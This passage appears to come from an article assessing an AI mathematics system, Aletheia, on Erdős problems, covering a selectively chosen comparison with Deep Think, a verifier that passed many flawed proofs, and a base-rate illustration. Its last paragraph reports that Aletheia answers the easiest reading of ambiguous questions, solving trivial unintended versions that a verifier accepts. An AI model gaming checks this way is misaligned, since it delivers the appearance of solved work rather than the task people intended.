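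Another comparison favors Aletheia because Feng and colleagues chose 13 problems that it had already solved, from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Deep Think solved eight of them while using about twice the compute, but the selection left out any problems that only Deep Think could solve.

The verifier also let many errors through. Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems listed as open and returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Of the 200 that mathematicians could clearly grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Even a good verifier could produce this result, because most attempts at such hard problems are wrong. For example, if 70 of the 700 attempts had been right, a verifier that accepted 90% of right solutions and 22% of wrong ones would have passed 63 right and about 139 wrong, close to the actual result. Revising until the verifier approves also gives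 a wrong solution several chances to pass.

Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 answered a version of the question that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Aletheia tends to interpret an ambiguous question in the way that is easiest to answer. Even a strict verifier will accept such a solution if it checks only whether the proof is valid, so its instructions also need to tell it to check what the question means.
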